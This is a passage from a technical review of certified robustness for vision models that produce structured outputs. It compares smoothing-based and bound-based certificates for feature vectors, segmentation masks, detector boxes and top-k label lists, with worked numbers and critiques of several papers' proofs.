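In the third group of experiments, small networks compressed and restored MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, or reconstructed them from 256 measurements. The perturbations had lengths of up to 1, and the output distance was total variation. For scale, Kumar and Goldstein put the largest possible distance between two images at 1,458 for MNIST and 5,766 for CIFAR-10, although their formula allows twice as much. This maximum is a poor measure of harm. A handwritten 1, drawn as a white bar 20 pixels tall and 3 wide, has a total variation of 46,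 so an attack that erased the digit completely would move the image by only about 3% of 1,458.

The smoothing error is the distance between the smoothed output and the original model's output when there is no attack. It was well below the certified bound in every experiment, so smoothing did not change the outputs much. The reconstruction networks had been trained on noisy images. Without that training, both the bounds and the smoothing error got worse, but the certificates still ruled out some outputs.

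All these certificates guarantee stability, meaning that the smoothed model's output under attack stays close to its own clean output, even if that clean output is wrong. If the detector has drawn its clean box around a face on a poster behind the person, the certificate guarantees that the attacked box stays on the poster.

### Averaging the outputs

When outputs are vectors, the smoothed model can return their average, which is simpler than searching for a centre. If the outputs have a limited length, the average can move only a limited distance. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation of length 2σ, a known bound limits this movement to 68% of the length of the longest possible output vector, which is a Euclidean distance of 19.0 for MNIST and 37.7 for CIFAR-10. The bound is the same for every input, and it is weak, since no two MNIST images are more than 28 apart. Kumar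 and Goldstein got smaller bounds on the same models with center smoothing, using Euclidean distance, at every perturbation size they tried, because center smoothing measures how much the outputs vary near each particular input.

An average can use local information as well. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify models that output a single number, such as the angle of a rotated digit. They estimate the variance C of the noisy outputs and find the worst function that is consistent with it. The average cannot move by more than a tolerance t as long as the perturbation is shorter than

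σ √(ln(1 + t²/C)).

If the noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the user tolerates a shift of 4 degrees, the certified radius is 1.27σ. Measuring how steeply the average output changes around the input can tighten the bound. For a perturbation of length σ, the variance alone limits the shift to 1.31 times the outputs' standard deviation. If the average is also flat at the input, the limit falls to 0.85 times. Zhang and Frank criticize earlier certificates for regression because they kept the smoothed output close to the original model's prediction, although users see only the smoothed output. Their certificate, like center smoothing, measures the shift from the smoothed model's output on the clean input.

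Averaging works poorly when the outputs fall into separate groups. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, give the example of a car at a junction that will either turn left ahead of an approaching vehicle or wait for it to pass. No driver would take the average of the two paths. Discarding extreme values before averaging doesn't help, and neither does median smoothing, which others have used for box coordinates. Figueiredo and colleagues sort the noisy outputs into clusters, average within each cluster, and return one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to its cluster's size. They prove a lower bound, valid for every perturbation up to a given length, on the probability that the result lies in one of several small regions, one per cluster. In a test with a controller steering a drone around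 obstacles, their method had 90% fewer collisions than the best earlier smoothing method.

Center smoothing avoids the impossible average because it returns an output that the model produced, but its bound can still be wide. At a perturbation of 1σ, R̂ must cover 88.6% of the outputs, so a second group containing more than about 11% of them makes R̂ span the whole gap between the groups. That width is appropriate if an attacker could move the model's output from one group to the other, but the bound doesn't show which outputs between the groups are possible.

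### A bound on the angle between features

Many systems convert an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarizes its content, and pass that vector to another component. Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two feature vectors, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

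Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the feature vectors of noisy copies and bound the angle by which an attack can turn the average. They first scale every feature vector to length 1. Each noisy copy then gets the score (1 + cosine)/2, where the cosine compares its feature vector with that of the clean image. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the smoothing bound holds for averages of such scores too, with the average score S in place of the share p. Converting the score back into a cosine gives

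cosine similarity ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. The conversion works because the average of the cosines equals the average vector's projection onto the clean vector. The average vector has a length of at most 1, so dividing by that length to get its own cosine can only raise the value.

Suppose the noisy feature vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 with the clean one, and σ is 0.5. Then S is 0.95, and a perturbation of length 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75. This guarantee has no factor of 3 or 10 because the method compares the attacked average directly with a fixed vector, the original model's feature for the clean image, whereas center smoothing compares two smoothed outputs.

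Xia and colleagues tested three widely used image encoders on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. The unmodified encoders were too sensitive to noise. With noise at σ = 0.5, the encoder CLIP had a certified similarity of at least 0.5 for only 2.6% of the photographs at a perturbation length of 0.25. The team added a network that removes noise from the image before encoding and another that corrects the features afterwards. With both networks, the share rose to 94.3% at the same length, but it was only 37.2% at a length of 0.5 and 0.8% at 0.75.

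A similarity of 0.5 still allows an angle of 60°, and whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the feature vector next. When the system uses the vector to pick the best caption from a list, the pick is safe as long as the similarity stays above a threshold set by the strongest rival caption:

√(1 − (s₁ − s₂)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the image's similarities to the best caption and to the rival, and ρ is the similarity between the two captions. With s₁ = 0.30, s₂ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.994, so a certified similarity of 0.5 would be useless.

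This probably explains much of the difference between the team's results on the two tasks. With 50 well-separated classes of photographs and the CLIP encoder, they certified the right class for 72.6% of the images at a length of 0.5. Ordinary randomized smoothing of the class label achieved 73.3%, so going through the feature vector lowered the figure by only 0.7 percentage points. With captions from a standard collection, many of which resemble each other, the figure was 3.6% for the same encoder and noise level.

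The team also put the smoothed encoders into captioning models. Under one strong attack, the share of acceptable captions from LLaVA rose from 1% to 65%. This improvement was measured but is not guaranteed, because the bound covers only the feature vector and the attack was far larger than any certified radius.

Center smoothing can also serve as such an intermediate step. *Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness* (2024) uses it to limit how far a model's internal representation moves when a person's sensitive attribute changes.

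### A test on attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image a score for how much it contributed to a classifier's decision. Attackers can scramble the map while leaving the decision unchanged, which could mislead a doctor who relies on it as an explanation. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, applied center smoothing to the maps of a digit classifier, with one minus the cosine similarity as the distance. The last column below converts their bounds into angles:

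| Perturbation length | Certified bound on 1 − cosine | Largest angle allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.207 | 102° |
| 0.2 | 1.729 | 137° |
| 0.3 | 1.843 | 147° |
| 0.4 | 1.907 | 155° |
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 176° |

Wang and Kong consider only cosines between 0 and 1. In that range the distance cannot exceed 1, so all five bounds are vacuous. But maps of this kind can have negative scores, so their cosine can fall to −1 and the distance can reach 2. With that maximum, the bounds exclude some maps but are still useless in practice. Two unrelated maps are typically about 90° apart, so even the tightest bound does not rule out an attacker replacing the map with an unrelated one. At a length of 0.5, the certificate excludes little more than an exact reversal of the map.

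The choice of distance partly explains this. One minus the cosine is half of a squared Euclidean distance, so it obeys only the relaxed triangle inequality. The angle obeys the exact one, and Kumar and Goldstein had already certified angles. If Wang and Kong multiplied R̂ by 10, as they did for LPIPS, then R̂ was only 0.12 to 0.20, which corresponds to angles of 28° to 37°. Tripling those angles would have given a guarantee of about 85° for the smallest perturbation, which barely excludes an unrelated map, and 111° for the largest, which does not exclude one.

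Wang and Kong propose a different bound, based on averaging the maps over noisy copies, but its proof contains an error. They correctly limit how far an attack can shift the average map, but then wrongly assume that a shift at right angles to the map turns it the most. A shift of the same length that points partly backwards can turn it further. For example, if the map has length 1 and the shift has length 0.8, a shift at right angles leaves a cosine of 0.78, but one pointing partly backwards can lower it to 0.6. If the shift can be longer than the map, it can reverse the map completely. Shifts that long are possible for every lower bound on the cosine that they report for MNIST and ImageNet, which range from 0.17 to 0.64. None of their attacks on MNIST pushed the cosine below the stated bound, but that does not prove the bound holds.

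## When the output is a mask or a list of boxes, what must stay the same?

A bound on the distance between two whole outputs does not show which part changed. In a street scene, the same small distance can mean a slightly ragged kerb outline or a missing pedestrian. Masks and lists of boxes have parts that people can name, so many researchers certify the parts instead. They must then decide how much weight to give each part, and whether the guarantee covers each part separately or all of them together.

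### How much does a small object count?

Suppose a model segments a road scene of one million pixels perfectly into ten classes, and an attack then turns a distant pedestrian of 400 pixels into road. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right class, drops by 0.04 percentage points. Mean IoU gives every class the same weight. For each class, it divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions by their combined area (intersection over union, or IoU), and then it averages over the classes. The result depends on who else is in the picture:

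| Measure | Score after the attack |
|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 99.96% |
| Mean IoU, if other pedestrians fill another 39,600 pixels | 99.9% |
| Mean IoU, if this is the only pedestrian | 90.0% |
| IoU for this pedestrian alone | 0% |

The danger to the pedestrian is the same in every row. It is even harder to see in the usual version of mean IoU, because the pixels of all test images are pooled before each class's IoU is computed. In a test set with four million pedestrian pixels, losing these 400 lowers the class's IoU by about 0.01 percentage points.

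*Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) recommends computing IoU per image or per object alongside the pooled figure, which reduces the bias toward large objects and lets researchers examine the worst cases. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tested the effect of object size by growing a predicted region until it filled an object. When the object was small and the image also contained a large one of the same class, mean IoU hardly changed. A variant that scores each object separately rose steadily regardless of the object's size.

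Most published attacks on segmentation fix a perturbation size and try to minimize pixel accuracy or mean IoU. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by Rony and coauthors that instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes at least a chosen percentage of the pixels. Neither criterion singles out the pedestrian. If the percentage is 99%, erasing the pedestrian doesn't count as a success, and if it is 0.04%, changing a few hundred border pixels counts as much as erasing the pedestrian.

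A defence can look effective on one measure and weak on another. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) ran strong attacks on models trained on attacked images. When only half of each training batch consisted of attacked images, the attacks brought pixel accuracy and both pooled and per-image mean IoU close to zero. Two models trained only on attacked images kept a respectable pixel accuracy, but both their mean IoU scores were very low. A third training method did better on pooled mean IoU than on per-image mean IoU, possibly because its models learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. In one illustration, the attacks deleted small birds completely while much of a large bird survived.

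### A vote for every pixel

Certifying a whole mask as one label fails because a single unstable pixel spoils the guarantee. Fischer and colleagues let the system leave such pixels out. Their algorithm, SegCertify, applies randomized smoothing to each pixel:

1. Run the segmentation model on a few noisy copies of the image (ten in most of the experiments) and note the most common class at each pixel.
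2. Run it on n new noisy copies and count how often each pixel gets that class.
3. For each pixel, test whether the true share of votes for the class exceeds a threshold τ, for example 75%.
4. Label the pixels that pass, after correcting for the number of tests, and abstain on the rest.
5. Report the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ) for all the labelled pixels.

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.17. A pixel with 99% of the votes gets the same radius as one with 80%, but an unstable pixel can no longer reduce the radius of the others.

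The Bonferroni correction in step 4 matters because an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels requires about 2.1 million tests. With 100 noisy copies, τ = 0.75 and a failure probability of 0.001 per pixel, a pixel needs 89 votes to pass. If every pixel sat just at the threshold, about a thousand or more could still pass wrongly in one image. The correction divides the failure probability by the number of tests, which raises the requirement to 98 votes and keeps the chance of any wrong pass in the image below 0.001.

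SegCertify normally uses the Holm correction, which is just as safe as Bonferroni and slightly more lenient. It sorts the pixels by the strength of their evidence, starts at the Bonferroni level, and relaxes the level as pixels pass. If 90% of the pixels have at least 98 votes, the others need only 97. Fischer and colleagues also describe a version that limits the chance of k or more wrong passes, rather than of any wrong pass. A few hundred wrong pixels would hardly affect pixel accuracy, but they could cover an entire distant pedestrian.

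The proof shows that each labelled pixel keeps its majority class within the certified radius. An attack of the full certified length can reduce that class's share of the votes from just over 75% to just over half, and SegCertify would then abstain on the pixel if it processed the attacked image. An attacker within the radius may therefore be able to blank out a labelled pixel but cannot give it another class. Fischer and colleagues state a stronger theorem, in which the thresholded output itself stays the same, but their proof doesn't establish it.

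They tested the algorithm on 100 images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 classes. These are the results at full resolution with τ = 0.75:

| System | Certified radius | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 97% | 0.81 | 0% |
| Network trained on noisy images | none | 91% | 0.57 | 0% |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% |
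| SegCertify, σ = 0.33 | 0.22 | 78% | 0.43 | 20% |
| SegCertify, σ = 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% |

Most of the loss in mean IoU comes from training with noise, before any certification. Shrinking the image to half its width and height before segmentation removes some of the noise, and with σ = 0.50 this raised accuracy to 86% and mean IoU to 0.54. The radii are small for images of this size. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.17 allows an attacker to change one colour value by 43 of 255 levels, or about 1,900 of the image's more than six million values by one level each. Certification took 93 seconds per image, compared with half a second for an ordinary prediction.

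Abstentions cluster where classes meet, which is harmless along the edge of a road but can leave a small object with no certified pixels. If a pedestrian is 10 pixels wide and 40 tall, and the system abstains in a 3-pixel band just inside the outline, 136 of the 400 pixels keep a certified label. With a 5-pixel band, none do. The certificate remains true in both cases, and the abstention rate for the image barely changes.

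Fischer and colleagues also certified models that label each point of a three-dimensional shape with the part it belongs to, such as the legs or seat of a chair. The best model had 78% certified accuracy, compared with 86% accuracy without certification, and abstained on 16% of the points. They attribute the greater difficulty to the task itself, because a point that moves far enough may belong to a different part, so its label should change.

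### Coarser labels instead of no label

A pixel often fails the test because the votes are split between similar classes. Suppose the model labels a pixel "car" in 50% of the noisy copies, "truck" in 40% and something else in 10%. SegCertify abstains at τ = 0.75, although the model labels the pixel as some kind of vehicle in 90% of the copies. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) certifies the coarser label in such cases.

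Their method needs a tree of classes in which, for example, "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle". The algorithm first averages the class probabilities at each pixel over a batch of noisy copies. The smaller the gap between the top two classes, the coarser the level it assigns to the pixel. It then draws new noisy copies, replaces each predicted class with its group at the chosen level, and runs the same test as SegCertify. The level has to come from the first batch because choosing it after seeing the new predictions would invalidate the test.

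Certified accuracy would give a system full credit for labelling every car just as an obstacle. Anani and colleagues therefore use a score that gives a correct coarse label less credit than a correct fine one. On Cityscapes and three other datasets, their method scored higher than SegCertify and abstained less.

When the predicted label for a pixel varies between "person" and "rider", the label "human" is still specific enough for a braking system. Grouping doesn't help when the prediction varies between "person" and "road", because no useful group contains both. The tree therefore reflects a judgment about which confusions are harmless, and a tree built for driving could be wrong for another purpose. For instance, a traffic survey that counts buses can't use the label "vehicle".

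### One perturbation for all pixels

Separate certificates for each pixel can be too pessimistic about the mask as a whole. If 10,000 pixels each have a certified radius below the attacker's limit, then for each pixel, some perturbation within that limit might change its class. But the attacker can apply only one perturbation to the image, and one that changes the first pixel's class may leave the others unchanged. A collective certificate bounds how many pixels a single perturbation can change.

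LocalizedLP, an earlier method by Schuchardt and coauthors, uses the fact that each pixel's label depends mostly on nearby parts of the image, so an attacker has to divide the perturbation among regions. Massena and colleagues report that LocalizedLP needed 153,600 noisy copies and 1,204 seconds for a Cityscapes image. Fischer and colleagues object that modern segmentation models also draw on distant parts of the image, which limits the gain from this approach.

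Massena and colleagues avoid sampling altogether. They build a segmentation network whose output can move at most L times as far as its input. The output here is the list of all class scores at all pixels, so an attack of length ε can move the entire list by at most Lε. The certificate follows in three steps:

1. To change a pixel's class, the attack has to close the gap M between its top two scores. The cheapest way is to lower one by M/2 and raise the other by M/2, a movement of length M/√2. The pixel's own radius is therefore at least R = M/(√2·L).
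2. Different pixels have separate scores, so the squares of the movements add up. An attack can flip a group of pixels only if the sum of their R² is at most ε².
3. Sort the pixels from the least to the most robust, and add up their R² until the sum exceeds ε². The number of pixels that fit is the most that any attack can flip.

Suppose every pixel in a million-pixel image has a radius of 0.01, and the attacker's limit is 0.1. Single-pixel certificates guarantee nothing, because every radius is below the limit. The collective certificate guarantees that at most 100 pixels flip, since 100 × 0.01² = 0.1².

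The same calculation works for any chosen set of pixels, so it can give a guarantee for a single object. Erasing all 400 pixels of the pedestrian in this image would take a perturbation of length √400 × 0.01 = 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, at least three quarters of those pixels stay labelled as pedestrian. Massena and colleagues define two questions that such a calculation can answer: how bad a chosen measure can get at a given perturbation size, and how large a perturbation it takes to worsen the measure to a given level. The measure can be pixel accuracy, the IoU of a class, the share of an object's pixels that the model misses, or agreement with the clean output, which is the only one that doesn't require the true mask.

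In the comparison with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, an abstention counted as an error:

| Perturbation length | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Bounded network | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify, 60 runs of the model | 53.5% | 60 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify, 80 runs | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Bounded network | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
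| 0.17 | SegCertify, 60 runs | 38.9% | 60 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, 120 runs | 84.8% | 63 s |

SegCertify gives better results when it has enough runs, partly because it can use a more accurate network. The bounded network is about 600 times faster, so certification during driving is conceivable. Its certificate is pessimistic because step 2 assumes that the attacker can move the scores in the most damaging direction, and many such movements may not correspond to any real image. In tests on photographs of pets, the gap between the certificate and what actual attacks achieved grew with the perturbation size.

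Massena and colleagues also certified a model that marks polyps, growths in the bowel, in endoscopy images. The certificate guarantees that the model misses at most 61% of the polyp pixels at a perturbation length of 0.1, 77% at 0.2, and 87% at 0.3. Marking only a third of a polyp's area may be good enough for a surgeon, who would still know where to look. But these figures summarize a whole test set, so the model could still miss some polyps completely. A bound for each polyp would be more informative, and the method could provide one.

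### Random and natural perturbations

Some guarantees for masks achieve larger perturbations by giving up protection against a worst-case attacker. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, draw random perturbations from the allowed set and enclose the resulting outputs in a region:

1. Run the model on about 4,000 randomly perturbed images and take the smallest convex region that contains all the outputs, after compressing them to a manageable number of dimensions.
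2. Draw 8,000 new perturbations and measure how far the model's outputs lie from this region.
3. Enlarge the region by a margin based on nearly the largest of these errors. This step uses conformal inference, which turns a sample of errors into a limit that new errors will rarely exceed.
4. Read off the range of every class score at every pixel. A pixel is "robust" if the lowest score of its clean class is above the highest score of every other class. It is "non-robust" if some other class wins in the same way, and otherwise "unknown".

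With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of perturbations drawn in the same way give an output inside the region. This guarantee covers all pixels at once, so the method needs no correction for millions of tests. The method took 5.6 minutes for a model that segments lungs and 18.3 minutes for one that segments street scenes.

An attacker would look in the remaining 0.1%. The most damaging perturbations can be so rare that 8,000 random draws almost never hit one. "Robust" in step 4 therefore means something much weaker than in SegCertify. The guarantee suits disturbances such as sensor noise or dirt on a lens, provided the random draws resemble them.

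In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) keep the worst-case guarantee but change the perturbation set. They look up the 500 images most similar to the input and measure how these vary. Then they add noise only along the directions of that variation, with more noise in directions where the images differ more. For portraits, the noise produces other plausible faces instead of grainy ones. The certified region is an ellipsoid stretched along the same directions, rather than a ball.

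They compared this with ordinary noise on portraits in which the model labels features such as eyes, lips and hair. Both methods used SegCertify's test with τ = 0.75:

| σ | Ordinary noise: mean IoU | Ordinary noise: abstention | Shaped noise: mean IoU | Shaped noise: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 74.03% | 1.88% | 74.60% | 0.48% |
| 0.10 | 60.76% | 3.60% | 73.37% | 2.45% |
| 0.30 | 29.87% | 23.61% | 67.62% | 7.52% |
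| 0.50 | 5.39% | 40.07% | 57.44% | 13.81% |
| 1.00 | 2.12% | 8.81% | 35.58% | 30.60% |

With ordinary noise, abstention fell from 40% to 9% between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, but the model's predictions at the higher noise level were poor. Its certified pixel accuracy was 27% and its mean IoU was near zero, as one would expect if it gave almost every pixel the same common label. A low abstention rate therefore means little without a measure of correctness. As ordinary noise increased, the small features (eyes, brows and lips) disappeared first.

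The two halves of the table describe different attacks. With ordinary noise, σ = 0.5 means a standard deviation of half the brightness range at every pixel, if values run from 0 to 1. With shaped noise, it means half of the variation among similar faces, which is much less in most directions. Niazi and colleagues point out that equal σ does not mean equal perturbation size. The ellipsoid also has no thickness outside the directions in which the neighbours vary. A typical pixel-level attack, however small, moves outside those directions, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

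The guarantee has two further problems. First, the proof keeps the noise fixed at the shape computed for the original image. A deployed system receives only the altered image and would compute the shape from that image's neighbours, so its output could differ from the certified one. Second, the perturbations open and close mouths and change the shape of lips and hair. When a mouth opens, the correct mask changes, so a certificate that the pixels keep their labels can guarantee a mask that is no longer correct.

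### Four ways to get a box wrong

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. An attack can damage the list in four ways, with different consequences for a car:

- A moved box puts an object in the wrong place or gives it the wrong size. The car may misjudge a distance.
- A missing box hides an object, and the car may drive into it.
- An invented box reports an object that isn't there, which may cause sudden braking in traffic.
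- A relabelled box is in the right place but has the wrong class. Mistaking a van for a lorry hardly matters, but mistaking a child for a traffic cone does.

The usual scoring rule merges these errors. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with a true box is at least 0.5. If a box's IoU slips from 0.51 to 0.49, the rule counts two errors, a missing object and an invented one, even though the box has barely moved. Average precision (AP) combines recall (the share of true objects that the detector finds) with precision (the share of its boxes that match a true object) over a range of confidence thresholds. AP alone doesn't show whether an attacker lowered it by hiding pedestrians or by inventing them.

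### Median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, gave the first certificate for object detectors. They run the detector on many noisy copies of an image and take the median of each box coordinate. The smoothing bound for yes-or-no questions then limits how far an attack can move the median. Take the question of whether the left edge of a box lies below position 120. If 92.5% of the noisy copies answer "yes", at least half still do after any perturbation up to 1.44σ, so the median stays below 120. In general, the median after an attack of length up to ε lies between two percentiles of the noisy outputs for the clean image:

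Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. An average would be much harder to bound, because a few extreme outputs can shift it a lot.

The method treats the label as a fifth coordinate and certifies it only if both percentiles give the same class. For the position, it takes the intervals of the four edges and finds the box within them that overlaps least with the true box. This worst box always has each edge at one end of its interval, so the method only needs to check 2⁴ = 16 boxes. If the worst box has an IoU of at least 0.5, the detection is certifiably correct. Because the comparison is with the true box, this guarantees more than agreement with the clean output, as long as the perturbation doesn't move the object.

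Taking the median of each edge separately can produce a box that no run returned. If three runs place an object between positions 0 and 10, 2 and 6, and 4 and 20, the medians give a box from 2 to 10. Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein applied to a detector that locates one face per photograph, avoids this problem.

Lists are harder to handle than single boxes because the method has to match boxes across noisy copies. Suppose an image shows three cars with their left edges at positions 100, 400 and 700, and the detector sorts its boxes from left to right. In 10% of the noisy copies it misses the first car, so the second car moves into first place, the third moves into second, and third place is empty. The 92.5th percentiles for the three places become 400, 700 and "empty". Missing the first car in those copies therefore voids the guarantee for all three cars, even though the detector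 found the other two perfectly every time.

Chiang and colleagues reduce the problem by sorting the boxes into bins before numbering them. Binning by label keeps a dog that is detected in only some copies from changing the numbering of the cars. Binning by position, with a three-by-three grid, separates cars in different parts of the image. But a box whose centre lies close to a grid line may fall into one cell in some copies and the neighbouring cell in others, as if one object had vanished and another had appeared. Any fixed matching rule has such borders, and a small movement across one can look like a large change in the list.

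Certified precision accounts for invented boxes by dividing the number of certifiably correct detections by the largest number of boxes that any attack could produce. For the denominator, Chiang and colleagues write that they count the places on the list that are "certifiably non-empty". Taken literally, this would not be enough to rule out invented objects, because an upper limit has to include every place that an attack could fill.

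They tested the detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with 2,000 noisy copies of each and perturbations up to 0.36:

| System | AP without attack | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 alone | 48.7% | none |
| Smoothed, boxes sorted by confidence, no bins | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| Smoothed, sorted by position, bins for label and position | 32.0% | 4.2% |
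| The same without removing noise first | 9.5% | 0.4% |

With the same detector and noise, better matching nearly doubled the AP without attack and more than tripled the certified AP. But certified AP was still very low, and two detectors that were more accurate than YOLOv3 on clean images reached only about 1.6%.

One published attack lowered the smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1%, and Chiang and colleagues conclude that the true robustness is probably much higher than the certified figure. But the attack used only 20 steps and five noisy samples per step, so the result is weak evidence for that conclusion. Part of the gap must come from the bound, which assumes that an attack can push all four edges of a box to their worst positions at once.

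### Bounding the overlap with interval arithmetic

In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues certify a single box without sampling. They developed their method, IBP IoU (also known as VerifIoU), for aircraft that locate a runway by camera. Existing verification software first passes the whole perturbation set through the network and returns an interval for each edge of the predicted box. The method then turns these intervals into a lower bound on the IoU with the true box.

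A simple way to do this is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a formula with the range of values it can take. Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10, and each edge of the predicted box may be off by up to 1 in either direction:

1. The predicted box measures at least 8 by 8 and at most 12 by 12, so its area lies between 64 and 144.
2. Its overlap with the true box lies between 64 and 100.
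3. The combined area equals 100 plus the predicted area minus the overlap. Its largest value is 100 + 144 − 64 = 180.
4. The lower bound on the IoU is therefore 64/180, or 0.36.

This bound is valid but loose because it combines the area of the largest box with the overlap of the smallest, and no single box has both. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues prove that the IoU can only rise as an edge approaches its true position, so the worst box has every edge at an end of its interval. Chiang and colleagues used the same fact. Here the worst of the 16 such boxes shrinks on all sides and has an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64. The box therefore passes a threshold of 0.5 under the exact bound, though it fails under the simple one.

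The difference was large in practice. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested two small networks, one that locates a handwritten digit on a black background and one that locates a runway, on 40 images each. The table gives the share of runway images for which they could prove an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Largest change per pixel value | Simple bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
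| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.0008 is only a fifth of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. The method did better when all pixels brightened by the same amount, certifying 66.7% of the images for a shift of 0.008, or two levels. The first step limits the method, because the intervals that the software returns widen quickly as the perturbation grows.

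Most of the instability appeared when the runway was far from the aircraft and looked small. A fixed IoU threshold allows fewer pixels of error on small objects. An error of one pixel on every side can lower the IoU to 0.64 for a 10-by-10 box, but only to 0.96 for a 100-by-100 box. Pixel accuracy has the opposite bias because small objects barely affect it. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues do not settle how far from the runway a landing system needs a stable box, or which IoU threshold to use.

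The networks that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues certify always return exactly one box, so the certificate covers moved boxes but not the other three errors. A full detector produces many overlapping candidates and then filters them. It keeps the one with the highest confidence, deletes the others that overlap it strongly, and repeats this with what remains. A small change in two confidence scores can change which candidate it keeps, so the final box may jump even though every candidate barely moved. The researchers leave this filtering step to future work.

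### Finding the car and placing its box

Some detectors combine a camera with a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies such systems against an attacker who turns the car in front by up to 30° or changes its distance. These changes to the scene alter so many pixels that no ball of practical size around the image would contain them. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the range of angles into steps of 0.1° and measure how far the camera image and the laser points move within each step. Median smoothing gives a bound that holds for that small movement, and the weakest bound over all the steps holds for the whole range. The argument assumes that the scene changes no more within a step than between its ends, which they checked by experiment.

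They certify two properties separately. One is that the system reports the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the other is that its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true one. For rotations of up to 20° in 62 simulated scenes, the results were:

| Detector | Sensors | Car certainly reported | Box certainly accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 100% |
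| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% |

Ranking the models by either column alone would give the wrong order. FocalsConv always detects that a car is present, but actual attacks pushed the IoU of its box below the threshold in every scene. SECOND places the box well, but with confidence so low that a system with a cut-off of 0.8 would discard it.

A car needs both properties in the same scene to brake in time, but Huang and colleagues do not report how often they hold together. For three of the detectors they never do, because one of the two figures is zero. For CLOCs, the two certificates hold in 31 and 43 of the 62 scenes, so both hold in at least 12 scenes and at most 31. Neither certificate limits how many vehicles an attack could make the system report where there are none.

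## When the output is a set of candidate answers, is covering the truth enough?

Some models are designed to return several labels. A photo service may show its five best guesses, and a diagnostic tool may list every disease that it can't rule out. Such a list is correct if it includes the true label, so other changes to the list need not count as errors. The natural guarantee is that no allowed perturbation can remove the true label from the list. This is a form of correctness, but a model can satisfy it by listing every possible label.

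### A place in the top k

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gave the first certificate for such lists. Its smoothed classifier collects votes from noisy copies of the input as usual, but returns the k labels with the most votes.

A label needs fewer votes for a place on the list than for first place. It can only drop out if k other labels have at least as many votes. Those k + 1 shares add up to at most 100%, so the label's own share would have to be 1/(k + 1) or less. The smoothing bound limits how fast the share can fall, which gives a certified radius of at least

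σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1))),

where p is a lower bound on the label's share of the votes. With σ = 0.5, a label with 40% of the votes has no certified radius for k = 1 and a radius of 0.21 for k = 3. Jia and colleagues get a larger radius by also using the rivals' shares. If the three strongest rivals have 35%, 15% and 10%, the attacker has to lift even the two weak ones past the label, and the radius rises to 0.26. Without further knowledge of the base classifier, no larger radius is possible.

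On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies per image, they certified at radius 0.5 that the true label stays in first place for 46.6% of the test images, in the top three for 57.8%, and in the top five for 62.8%. On CIFAR-10 the top-three figure was 67.2%, but three labels picked at random from the ten would include the true label 30% of the time.

### Several true labels

A street photo may show a person, a bicycle and a dog, so it has three true labels. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) certifies how many of an image's true labels must remain among the k labels the model returns. As with pixels, certifying each label separately is too pessimistic, because an attacker may be able to remove either "person" or "bicycle" but not both with the same perturbation. MultiGuard therefore also bounds the combined votes of groups of true labels.

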